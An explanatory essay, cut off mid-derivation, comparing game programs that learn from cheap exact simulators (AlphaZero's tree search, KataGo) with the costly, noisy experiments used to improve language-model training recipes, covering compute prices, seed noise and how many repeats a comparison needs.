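# Cheap exact game simulators and costly noisy machine-learning experiments

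## The comparison and why it is made

Programs that play chess or Go choose a move by trying out continuations on a simulator, a program that applies the rules of the game, and keeping the move that leads to the best results. AI researchers also choose among many possible actions and find out which are good by trying them, but each trial is a machine-learning experiment that can occupy expensive hardware for hours or weeks. Game programs became much stronger in the 2010s, once neural networks learned to judge a position without playing it out. The comparison raises the question of whether a similar trained judgement, applied to experiments, would let AI researchers run fewer of them.

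### What an experiment in AI research is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A small language model has hundreds of millions of them. To train the network, a computer feeds it a batch of examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes during training. The schedule, the data, the design of the network and many other settings make up the training recipe.

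In an experiment, a team changes part of its training recipe, trains a network with the new version and measures the result. Suppose the team is considering two new learning-rate schedules. One lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, and the other holds it high for most of the run and then cuts it steeply. Either takes a few lines of code. To learn which is better, the team trains a network with each and tests both on text kept out of the training data. The result of that test is the *validation score*. For language models it is usually a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the text, so lower is better. If the old recipe reaches a loss of 3.00 and the gradual schedule reaches 2.98, the improvement is 0.02.

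Chance also affects the result. The computer picks the initial weights at random and shuffles the examples, and the *random seed* is the number that starts its random-number generator. With a different seed, the gradual schedule might end at 2.99 or 2.97. A team that has the budget for only one seed per schedule therefore has trouble telling a better schedule from a luckier run. Even inexpensive experiments can have this problem. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduces a published model with four training runs at about six dollars each, but it uses only one seed per configuration and therefore cautions readers about comparisons between them.

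The usual unit of cost is the *GPU-hour*, one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most neural-network training. The hours add up across chips. *Search From the Start* (2026) gives about 316 GPU-hours for training small language models on Wikipedia with 16 chips, which comes to some 20 hours by the clock. (Chips differ in speed, so GPU-hours on two different models of chip are only roughly comparable.)

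Now set a chess player beside the team. The player can give up a bishop to capture a rook, or can make a quiet move that brings a knight closer to the enemy king. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and reward, the *state* is the situation in which the decision falls: here, the position on the board and whose turn it is. The *action* is the move. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, carry both terms over to research. Their state is the task (which model, how large, what training budget, which starting recipe) together with the record of experiments so far. Their action is a proposed change to the recipe, and its payoff is

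gain = validation loss of the starting recipe − validation loss after the change.

The two schedules are therefore two actions available in the same state, like the capture and the quiet move. The parallel is limited because a chess move changes the board for the rest of the game, whereas every experiment in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same reference recipe. Each experiment only adds to the record of results, which changes how much the team knows.

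### Why the choice of experiment matters

Wang and colleagues observe that AI agents can now propose changes faster than they can run them, since testing a plausible change takes far more resources than generating one. Earlier results also don't settle new cases. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a different learning-rate schedule may help with one model and budget but do harm with another, so a team can't simply look up the best schedule.

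A machine-learning team also can't try everything. In one set of searches in *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), 20 GPU-hours was enough for 60 training runs of 20 minutes each or 12 runs of 100 minutes each. With that budget, a team with 60 candidate schedules could test all of them briefly or 12 of them at length. If it chose the longer runs, it would have to pick the 12 without experimental results.

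*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It measures the experimental part with a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and another researcher needs 20, the second researcher has a multiplier of 2. Better taste would therefore let a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips make some of the progress that would otherwise require more chips.

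The comparison comes up in forecasts of automated AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptical position before arguing against it. On the sceptical view, machine learning is an empirical subject, so finding out what works requires experiments. Experiments take compute, and past a certain point adding more AI researchers to write them makes no difference.

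### The argument from games

Long before any chess program learned to evaluate positions, programs used hand-built evaluation functions, which give each position a number. The simplest ones add up the values of the pieces, so trading a bishop for a rook usually counts as a good exchange. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, combined more than 8,000 factors in its function, according to Quanta Magazine. But hand-built functions are rough guides, and these programs compensated by examining millions of positions.

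A value network replaces the hand-built function with a trained one. It learns from positions in many games, along with each game's final result, and its estimates move towards those results. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo with present-day tools, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* why this helps so much. A Go game can run to 300 moves with up to 361 choices at each, so no computer can play through all the continuations. A value network can quickly estimate who is winning, much as a strong human player can at a glance, and this estimate stands in for a huge number of games played to the end. The search can then be shallower, and a second network, the policy network, narrows it by proposing which moves deserve attention.

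AlphaGo's policy network could defeat leading Go programs that built enormous search trees, even though it did no search itself (Google's *AlphaGo*, 2016). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program of the conventional type. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. That ratio overstates the saving in compute, because AlphaZero has to pass every position through a large network on specialised chips. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides firmer evidence because it counts compute on both sides. It uses Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite edges of a board. Each tenfold increase in training compute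 let a program play equally well with about 15 times less search compute, until it was searching only a single position.

When the argument is applied to research, a training run corresponds to a game played to the end. A team without judgement has to run two training schedules to compare them. A network with trained judgement could estimate the gain from each schedule using the recipe and the record of past results, and the team would then spend GPU-hours only on the cases that looked promising or too close to call. The savings should be larger than in games, because skipping a simulation saves a chess program a fraction of a second, while skipping a training run saves a laboratory hours on expensive hardware. If a network could estimate the value of a schedule the way a value network estimates the value of a position, each discovery might take far less compute, on this project and on later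 ones.

The researchers behind AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate forerunner, suggested early on that their method might help with finding new materials and with protein folding (Quanta Magazine, 2017). Both problems require finding the best of an extremely large number of possibilities. AI research fits that description well enough, but the description leaves out how the possibilities would be judged.

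### The objection

Game-playing programs learn from the outcomes of games, which take very little computation to produce. Jones could run about a thousand test matches a second on one consumer graphics card. On the same kind of card, a program went from random moves to perfect play on a nine-by-nine Hex board in a little under three hours, including the time spent playing all the games it learned from.

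Compare one language-model experiment. Lin and colleagues put the cost of training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens (pieces of words) at about 45 GPU-hours, on a far faster chip. That buys one outcome. They then work out what it would take to train a proposer of experiments by reinforcement learning with a real run behind every reward. A modest programme has 100 updates, with 32 research states in each and 8 proposals per state:

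100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 outcomes

25,600 × 45 GPU-hours = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

At their prices the bill is over $16 million, for judgement about small models.

The high cost of experiments does not by itself defeat the argument from games. Let *c* be the cost of one experiment, *M* the number of outcomes needed to train the judgement, and *S* the number of experiments that the judgement later makes unnecessary. Leaving aside the cost of training the judging network itself, the investment pays off when *S* × *c* is greater than *M* × *c*, or simply when *S* is greater than *M*. The cost per experiment cancels because it raises the saving from each skipped run and the expense of learning which runs to skip in the same proportion. The difficulty is therefore the number of experiments involved, along with finding the money up front. A chess program can learn from millions of games and then use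 what it learned in any number of later ones. A research group would have to skip more than 25,600 runs of the same size before it broke even on the programme that Lin and colleagues cost out, and many groups will never run a tenth that many.

There are ways to loosen the condition. *M* may be much smaller than in games, because a language model that judges experiments already knows something about models and training methods, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason to use one. Human researchers evidently manage with few outcomes. Chris Olah, a researcher known for work on the inner workings of neural networks, wrote in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing an idea often takes months, so a person gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste in a year. Olah advises seeking quicker feedback, for instance by asking a mentor to score ideas from 1 to 10, and accepting that it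 will be less reliable than doing the experiment.

Machines can also use experimental outcomes to train judgement that spares later experiments. A net saving is much easier to achieve if each outcome used for training takes less compute than each experiment spared. A learned model that predicts experimental results could supply such outcomes, and so could small training runs that stand in for large ones. The benefit then depends on whether these outcomes agree with those of the full experiments.

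### Five properties of an outcome

A chess game and a training run differ in at least five ways, which the words "cheap" and "costly" describe only loosely. A remedy can fix one of these differences without changing the others.

*Cost per outcome* is the compute or money needed to produce one finished result. Playing a game to its end after the bishop's capture takes very little compute. Training a model to completion on the gradual schedule takes an amount that depends on the model's size and the quantity of data. A team can reduce this by training a smaller model for less time, at some risk to the next property.

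*Exactness* means that a trial always gives the answer that the real thing would give. After bishop takes rook, the simulator shows the position that the rules prescribe. A program may still misjudge which side is better, but it has the position right. Trials of the schedules have no such guarantee. A new seed changes the score, and the gradual schedule may work better on a small network while the steep cut works better on a large one. Wang and colleagues allow for the variation between seeds by defining the quantity to predict as a recipe's median gain over the runs that might occur.

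*Clarity of the result* is how easily one can tell from the outcome which side did better. Human Go players end a game by agreeing on who holds what, while programs use a version of the rules, known as Tromp-Taylor, that lets a computer score any final board without dispute. A win is little evidence about any single move, so programs average over very many games. A validation score can be unclear in more ways. The steep schedule might lower the loss but leave the model worse at some task that users care about. A poor score might come from a bug in the code rather than from the idea, a difficulty that the host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised with Jang on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Two changes that each help when tried alone may not help together. These problems remain even when a result is perfectly repeatable, which is why clarity is separate from exactness.

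*Delay* is the time between the choice and the result. More chips can shorten it without reducing the total compute. For example, 45 GPU-hours split evenly across eight chips take a little under six hours. Delay matters because later choices build on earlier results, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish serial from parallel compute. A longer run of experiments gives more rounds of learning, whereas a larger cluster only gives more experiments per round. A team that knows by noon that the gradual schedule won can test a variant of it that afternoon. If the result takes a month, the team gets about a dozen rounds a year, however many schedules it tries in each.

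*Number of outcomes* is how many finished results there are to learn from. It depends on cost and delay, but also on how results are produced and how long they stay useful. Self-play, in which a program plays against itself, produces new games as long as the computer runs. An experiment can't start until a person or an agent has thought of a change and written working code for it. Chess games also remain useful as evidence because the rules don't change, while findings about learning-rate schedules apply to particular models and budgets and may go out of date. Jang suspects that this has already happened in Go research, where several tricks that once sped up the training of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, seem to matter less on newer chips.

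## How game search uses an exact simulator

AlphaZero uses its simulator both to choose moves during a match and to produce the millions of self-play games it learns from. In both cases it uses Monte Carlo tree search. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2020) dates the method to 2006, ten years before AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The older approach was to look as far ahead as possible while examining every reply. Monte Carlo tree search instead grows a tree of possible moves one simulation at a time, using most of its simulations on moves that have done well so far.

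### Choosing one move

A neural network with two outputs guides the search. For any position, the first output gives each legal move a probability, called its *prior*. The second output is the value *v*, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, which AlphaGo Zero combined into one (DeepMind, 2017).

For each move *a* in the tree, the program stores three numbers. *P*(*a*) is the prior. *N*(*a*) is the visit count, the number of simulations that have passed through the move. *Q*(*a*) is the average value those simulations returned, and it is set to 0 until the first visit.

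A simulation is one trip down the tree and back up. It begins with selection: at each position, the program follows the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT,

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *k* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

where *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The constant *k* sets the balance between the two. AlphaZero's published settings, which a post in *Alphazero news*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, reproduces, start *k* at 1.25 and let it rise very slowly. KataGo uses 1.1, according to Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

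Selection ends when the program reaches a move it has not tried. It applies the rules of the game to get the resulting position and adds that position to the tree (expansion). The network then estimates the position's value and assigns priors to the moves from it (evaluation). If the game is over at that position, the program takes the result from the rules and skips the network. The program then carries the value back up the path, updating the visit count and average value of every move on it (backup). The value changes sign at each level because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

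Suppose the chess player who could either capture a rook or make a quiet knight move is White and has no other legal moves. The network gives the capture a prior of 0.7 and the knight move 0.3, and *k* stays at 1.25. All the values below are invented and are from White's point of view.

On the first simulation, neither move has any visits, so both score 0, and the program breaks the tie by trying the move with the higher prior, the capture. The network gives the resulting position a value of −0.2, perhaps because Black gets an attack worth more than the rook. The capture now has one visit and an average of −0.2.

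On the second simulation the scores are

capture: −0.2 + 1.25 × 0.7 × √1 / 2 = 0.24
knight move: 0 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.38

The program tries the knight move, and the network values the result at +0.3. On the third simulation the scores are

capture: −0.2 + 1.25 × 0.7 × √2 / 2 = 0.42
knight move: 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √2 / 2 = 0.57

The knight move scores highest again. The position after it is already in the tree, so the program goes a level deeper and picks Black's reply by the same rule, applied from Black's side. Suppose it picks a rook retreat, and the network values the resulting position at +0.1. The knight move now has two visits, and its average falls to (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. A fourth simulation would go back to the capture, which would now score 0.56 against the knight move's 0.42.

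If the search stopped after three simulations, the program would play the knight move, which has two visits to the capture's one. Choosing by visits is safer than choosing by average, because a high average can come from a single lucky evaluation, while a move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search explores it further.

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move. To avoid playing the same game repeatedly, it mixes noise into the priors of the current position, with a weight of one quarter, and for the first 30 moves of a game it chooses each move with probability proportional to its visit count. In matches it plays the most visited move.

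### How a finished game becomes training data

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random. At every turn, the program stores the position along with *π*, the share of visits that each move received in the search. In the example, *π* would be 1/3 for the capture and 2/3 for the knight move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches *z* to every stored position, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was.

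Suppose White wins a game that lasts 80 turns. The 40 positions with White to move get *z* = +1, and the 40 with Black to move get −1. A position in which White was close to losing gets the same +1 as the position just before checkmate. The single result produces 80 labels for the value network without anyone having to judge the positions.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which Silver and colleagues define for each position as

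loss = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error in the value. If the network gave the example position a value of 0.1 and White went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training raises *v*. The second term compares the network's priors, *p*, with the visit shares. It is 0.92 with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, and would fall to its minimum of 0.64 if the priors matched the visit shares of 1/3 and 2/3. Training therefore shifts the priors towards the knight move. The third term is a small constant, *c*, times ‖*θ*‖², the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, *θ*. It keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

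AlphaGo Zero had trained in almost the same way. It played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations per move, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). But a new version of its network had to win 55% of its games against the current best version before it could be used to generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

For each game, AlphaZero's training consisted of 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions in each step. The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues gives these figures:

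| | Chess | Shogi (Japanese chess) | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time for 800 simulations | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |

The chess run therefore used about 2.9 billion training positions, or some 65 per game. With so many games available, there was little need to train on any of them twice. The later journal version, Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gives the same training times for chess and shogi but 13 days for Go. It also reports that independent training runs all reached similar strength, so the outcome did not depend on a lucky seed.

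### Why rollouts are not free

Game programs can simulate moves with very little computation, which people sometimes cite as the reason they learn so well. However, evaluating the resulting positions takes significant computation.

The earliest programs to use Monte Carlo tree search had no trained network. When they reached a new position, they played random moves for both sides until the game ended and used the result as their evaluation. Each move took almost no computation, but one random game is weak evidence about who is winning, so a program needed a great many of them. AlphaGo's search averaged its value network's estimate with the result of a game played quickly to the end. Eric Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that these quick games tied the estimates to real results and were most useful near the end of a game, but that later versions of AlphaGo did without them. Jang also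 left them out of a 2026 rebuild, and the search ran much faster.

Each AlphaZero rollout stops at the first new position it reaches and uses the value network's estimate of that position. This replaces hundreds of quickly simulated moves with one evaluation by a large neural network, and these evaluations account for most of the computation. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips built for neural networks. Training the network on those games took only 64 second-generation TPUs according to the preprint, or 16 according to the journal version.

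With 5,000 chips working for 9 hours to play 44 million chess games, each game took about 3.7 seconds on one chip. At 40 milliseconds per search, that is enough time for roughly 90 moves and more than 70,000 simulations. Even with a perfect simulator, then, a useful outcome takes some computation, though a tiny amount compared with a training run.

### What is exact and what is noisy

The rules enter AlphaZero's search in three places, which Silver and colleagues list. They determine the position that follows a move, whether the game is over, and who has won. In all three the simulator agrees with the real game. (The exception is that training cut off very long chess games and counted them as draws. The published settings put the limit at 512 moves.)

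The result of one game is still a noisy measure of how good a position was. Self-play chooses some moves at random, and a player with a won position may blunder 20 moves later, so the same position can lead to a win (+1) in one game and a loss (−1) in the next.

Suppose that from a certain position White wins 60% of games, draws 30% and loses 10%. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the average result is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which no single game can produce. The squared error (*z* − *v*)² between the result *z* and the prediction *v* is smallest on average when *v* equals the average result, so training on many such games moves *v* towards 0.5. The average of *n* games typically differs from the true average by about 0.67 / √*n*, which is 0.07 after 100 games and 0.007 after 10,000.

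Few positions outside the opening come up more than once, so the averaging has to be across similar positions. The network does this because it evaluates them all with the same weights. The average also changes as the players improve, so AlphaZero drew its training positions from the most recent million games.

Noise also affects comparisons of finished programs. In the journal version's main chess match, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. A single game would most likely have been a draw and made the programs look equal, but AlphaZero's advantage is clear over 1,000 games.

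The search also uses averaging to reduce the value network's errors. Silver and colleagues contrast this with the search in conventional chess programs, which assumes best play by both sides and so passes the value of a single position all the way up the tree. If the network badly overrates that position, the program can choose the wrong move. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of many positions, so their errors tend to cancel. This works because the simulator gets the positions themselves right. An inexact simulator would add a second kind of error, since the network would be evaluating positions that the real game might never reach.

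### What the search gains from the simulator

The second simulation in the worked example went back to the starting position and tried the knight move instead of the capture. A program can do this because a position is only a small amount of data, and the simulator can continue from any position it receives. Every alternative therefore starts from exactly the same position, so a difference in value between two moves can't come from their starting points.

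The program can return to positions from old games. In an experiment that Jang described on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the rebuilt program took random positions from stored games and searched them again with its latest network, which gave each one a new target. This worked, and it kept the chips busier than playing games in order, but it was wasteful when the current program would never reach those positions.

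The search also produces better training targets than the network alone. In the example, the network assigned 0.7 to the capture and 0.3 to the knight move. After three simulations, the search favoured the knight move two to one, because it had evaluated where each move led. Training then moves the network's initial estimate towards the search result, so the next search starts from a better estimate. DeepMind said that in AlphaGo Zero each iteration brought a small gain, which raised the quality of the self-play games and made the next network more accurate.

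The alternative to tree search would be to reward every move made by the winning side. In Jang's example, two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49 because it happens to find a single better move. Only one of the 30,000 moves provides a useful lesson, and the program can't tell which one from the results. Tree search avoids this problem by working out a target for every move, including the loser's. For StarCraft, a video game that is much harder to search this way, developers first trained a separate player to beat a fixed opponent and then used its choices as the targets.

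Search does not always improve on the network's first guess. If the value network misjudges the positions at the ends of the branches, those errors travel up the tree, and the search can recommend a worse move. Jang warned that this can happen when programs resign lost games early, because the network then trains on few finished endgames and loses its ability to score them. One remedy is to forbid resignation in a tenth of the games, so that some always reach a result that the rules can score. Without these exact final scores, the network would be learning from its own estimates rather than from actual results.

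### How cheap a strong Go program became

Almost no one else had access to the 5,000 chips AlphaZero used. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years. In 2019, Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, passed ELF's strength with KataGo, which trained from random play on about 27 GPUs for 19 days. That is roughly 1.4 GPU-years, a fiftieth of ELF's GPU time. KataGo played 4.2 million games, each taking about 10 seconds of GPU time.

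Much of the reduction in compute came from learning more from each game. Wu pointed out that the value network receives only one noisy result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy output benefits from deep searches. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and briefly on the rest, and stored only the deeply searched turns for training. It also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point of the board at the end. If one misjudged corner decides a game, the ownership map shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. Without the ownership and score predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

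Making KataGo stronger took much more compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of the program's weaknesses, puts the original training at 513 GPU-days and the training of later, stronger networks at more than 15,000.

Jang's rebuild lowered the cost again. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang reported a donation of about $10,000 in computing, of which about $4,000 went on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final run. Newer chips helped, and so did language models that wrote much of the code. Jang said in the interview that the version online had trained against KataGo's networks, although the project's page, AutoGo, describes the network as trained from self-play. A run from random play was still being checked. The $3,000 is therefore the cost of catching up when a strong opponent is already available, and learning from the rules alone may cost more.

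Finding out which training methods work was still expensive in both projects. Wu measured each technique's contribution by removing it and training KataGo again for about two days. Together, the measured techniques accounted for a speed-up of about 9 times, well short of KataGo's 50-fold speed-up over ELF. Wu suspected that the short runs understated the gains, since the benefits of several techniques were still growing when the runs stopped, but could not afford longer runs.

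## What one machine-learning experiment costs and how clearly it answers

Wu's two-day tests of KataGo's training techniques were machine-learning experiments. Go has an exact simulator, but simulating the game isn't enough to determine which way of training a network works better. Teams that build language models also have to find this out by experiment, and their experiments cost more.

### The price of one outcome

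Lin and colleagues price an hour on Nvidia's B200 chip at $14.208, so their 45-GPU-hour example costs about $640 per outcome. Nobody ran the programme of 25,600 such outcomes, so its $16 million cost is only an estimate. The 300 runs in their main set of real experiments took 4,223 GPU-hours in total and cost $60,000, or about $200 each. Most of these runs took well under 45 GPU-hours.

By contrast, AlphaZero played about 980 chess games per chip-hour, based on figures from Silver and colleagues. At that rate, it could play about 44,000 games in the 45 chip-hours needed for one language-model outcome. The gap would probably be wider on equal hardware, because AlphaZero's TPUs were much older and slower than a B200. But a training run produces a score with several meaningful digits, while a game produces only a win, a draw or a loss, so one experiment can provide as much evidence as many games.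 The arithmetic below gives a rough idea of how many.

Experiments also differ greatly among themselves. Wang and colleagues assembled 2,653 of them, which together used 171,862 hours on H100 chips, the generation before the B200. The average is 65 GPU-hours, but it hides a wide range:

| Kind of experiment | Runs | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the software that serves a finished model | 555 | 16 |
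| Training a 100-million-weight model (OLMo3) from scratch | 480 | 18 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics from another model's solutions | 280 | 37 |
| Training a 153-million-weight model (Qwen3) from scratch | 132 | 117 |
| Reinforcement learning on programming problems, 7 billion weights | 149 | 407 |

Training runs that reward a model for writing programs make up 6% of the runs but 35% of the hours. The model has to write many programs before it gets any reward, and writing them also uses chip time. One such run costs about as much as 25 tests of serving software. A research group that wants to learn from many outcomes can therefore collect them most easily from the cheap experiments, even if those don't address the questions it cares about most.

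### What laboratories spend

The largest AI laboratories spend billions of dollars a year on research compute. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. More than half of that, or over $4.45 billion, went on research and development, and less than a third went on serving customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, puts Anthropic's research compute for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion, based on press reports, so the company seems to have spent more on research compute in those six months than in the whole previous year. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

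Only part of the research money pays for experiments in the sense used here. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) report that it also pays for the final run that produces a released model, for synthetic training data, and for whole models that the company never releases. Their main finding is that the final run accounts for less than half of the spending. Most of the money goes to finding out what to do in that run and preparing for it.

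If Anthropic had spent its entire $4.1 billion for 2025 on runs like the one Lin and colleagues price, it would have had about 6.4 million outcomes, roughly a seventh of the number of chess games that AlphaZero played in 9 hours. This calculation uses the rental price of chips, and a large laboratory pays less per chip-hour. But to match AlphaZero's number of games, it would have to pay about a seventh of the rental price. It would then have learned a great deal about small models, with no money left to train a large one.

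Large runs are much scarcer, though laboratories do not publish a count of them. The number of released models is a lower limit, because it leaves out abandoned models and the trial runs that Epoch AI calls "derisking runs" in its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. If a large run costs $100 million, a budget of $4.1 billion covers at most 41, even if none of it goes to small experiments, and a value network trained on 41 games would be useless.

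### Waiting for results

The 300 runs that Lin and colleagues collected would take 510 hours, or about three weeks, if done one after another. A team with about 2,500 chips could start them all at once and finish when the longest one did, but no experiment would have benefited from the results of another.

A simple search shows what this costs. Suppose a team wants the best learning rate for a new model. It knows that as the rate goes up, the loss falls to a minimum and then rises again, and for the moment there is no noise. The team tries seven evenly spaced rates at once. The best rate must lie between the two neighbours of the winner, which is a quarter of the original range. Two more rounds of seven, each inside the range that remains, narrow it to a sixty-fourth. To get the same precision in one round, the team would need 127 evenly spaced rates. At 45 GPU-hours a run, with eight chips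 on each run:

three rounds of 7: 21 × 45 = 945 GPU-hours, finished in about 17 hours
one round of 127: 127 × 45 = 5,715 GPU-hours, finished in under 6 hours

The team uses six times as much compute to get its answer in a third of the time. A learning rate is an easy case because the team can list all 127 candidates in advance. But often nobody would have thought of the second experiment in a line of work before seeing the results of the first.

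Spreading a single run over more chips also helps only up to a point. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so extra chips can make an update faster, but the updates still have to run one after another.

This problem hardly affected AlphaZero. It trained on its most recent million games and played a million chess games about every 12 minutes, so its training data soon reflected whatever the network had learned. Its chess training lasted 9 hours. In that time, a team running 45-GPU-hour experiments on eight GPUs each would have finished one round and been partway through the second.

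Researchers also name the wait for experiments as a problem. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Most said that the running time of experiments would then be the main limit on progress, and their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips.

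The interviews took place in March 2024 with only five researchers, all from the interviewers' own professional networks. These researchers said that coding time usually limited small experiments, while running time limited large ones. Language models have since taken over much of the coding, so running time should now limit more of the small experiments too.

### Why the same recipe gives different scores

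*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the two effects of a random seed, on the starting weights and on the order of the training examples, using a model with 300 million weights. The researchers trained the model five times varying both, five times varying only the starting weights, and five times varying only the order. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072, respectively. If the two effects added like independent errors, varying both would have given about 0.0105, so apparently either one alone produces nearly all of the spread. Five runs give only a rough standard deviation, so the ranking of the three figures means little. The paper cites Summers and Dinneen (2021) and Jordan (2024), who also found that a small disturbance early in training produces most of the variation that a full change of seed would.

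Training a model twice with the same random seed can give different results, because a graphics chip adds up long lists of numbers in whatever order the pieces become ready. It rounds after each addition, so a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Thousands of updates can magnify that change into a visibly different model. The team can remove this source of variation by forcing the chip to add in a fixed order, but that usually makes it slower.

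The benchmark also adds noise, because it is a finite set of questions and a different set of equal difficulty would have given a different score. For a model that answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard deviation from this cause is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that solves 30%, that is 1.4 percentage points on a thousand questions and 8.4 points on thirty. AIME'24, a set of competition problems that researchers often use to test mathematical reasoning, has thirty questions.

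A language model's output is also partly random, so a trained model can get a different score each time it is run on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models on the same tests with 20 different seeds each. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points and were largest on short tests such as AIME'24, where one more correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

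When researchers report an error bar, it usually covers only the uncertainty from using a finite number of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), that error bar was 3.4 points either way on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The researchers then repeated their fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with only the seeds changed, and the results varied about twice that much. They wrote that they had been comparing recipes on differences "finer than our ruler could resolve".

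The score can also depend on when the team stops training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined the last 30 checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training, of models with a billion weights. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. The paper also compared 20 such models, ten trained with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these models. A team can therefore get a rough idea of how noisy a benchmark is from the checkpoints of one training run, without repeating the run, though the relationship is only a correlation.

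An experiment's score also depends on how the idea is implemented, which has nothing to do with chance. "Hold the learning rate high and then cut it steeply" doesn't specify when to cut the rate or how far, so two programmers will implement it differently. Lin and colleagues use a language model to turn each proposal into code. The resulting score applies only to that implementation, and repeating the run with new random seeds won't show whether another would have done better.

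The rows below show recent measurements of the noise in each setting. They can't be ranked because their units differ. *Bits per byte* is a form of validation loss that measures the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the test text.

| Source | What the researchers repeated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 486 million weights, 8 billion tokens, 3 runs | standard deviation 0.0008 bits per byte |
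| Lin and colleagues | 153 million weights, 4 billion tokens, 3 runs | standard deviation 0.0056 bits per byte |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million weights, 200 million tokens, 5 runs | standard deviation 0.0082 in loss |
| Heineman and colleagues | last 30 checkpoints, 1 billion weights | range of 1.7 points on ARC Challenge |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | fine-tuning with new seeds | about twice the test's ±3.4 points |

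The sevenfold difference between the two figures from Lin and colleagues may be partly due to chance, because three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it, or from 0.0004 to 0.005 for the larger model. Three runs therefore give a team a rough idea of how good its recipe is, but only a very poor estimate of the noise, which determines how many runs it needs.

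### How many repeats a comparison needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether recipe B beats recipe A by some amount *D*. It runs each recipe *n* times and compares the averages. If a single run has seed noise *s* (its standard deviation), the average of *n* runs has *s*/√*n*, and the difference between two such averages has

standard error = *s* × √(2/*n*)

The team has to guard against two mistakes. It might declare a difference when there is none. By convention, researchers accept this 5% of the time, which means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. Or it might miss a real difference. To catch a real difference 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), *D* has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. So

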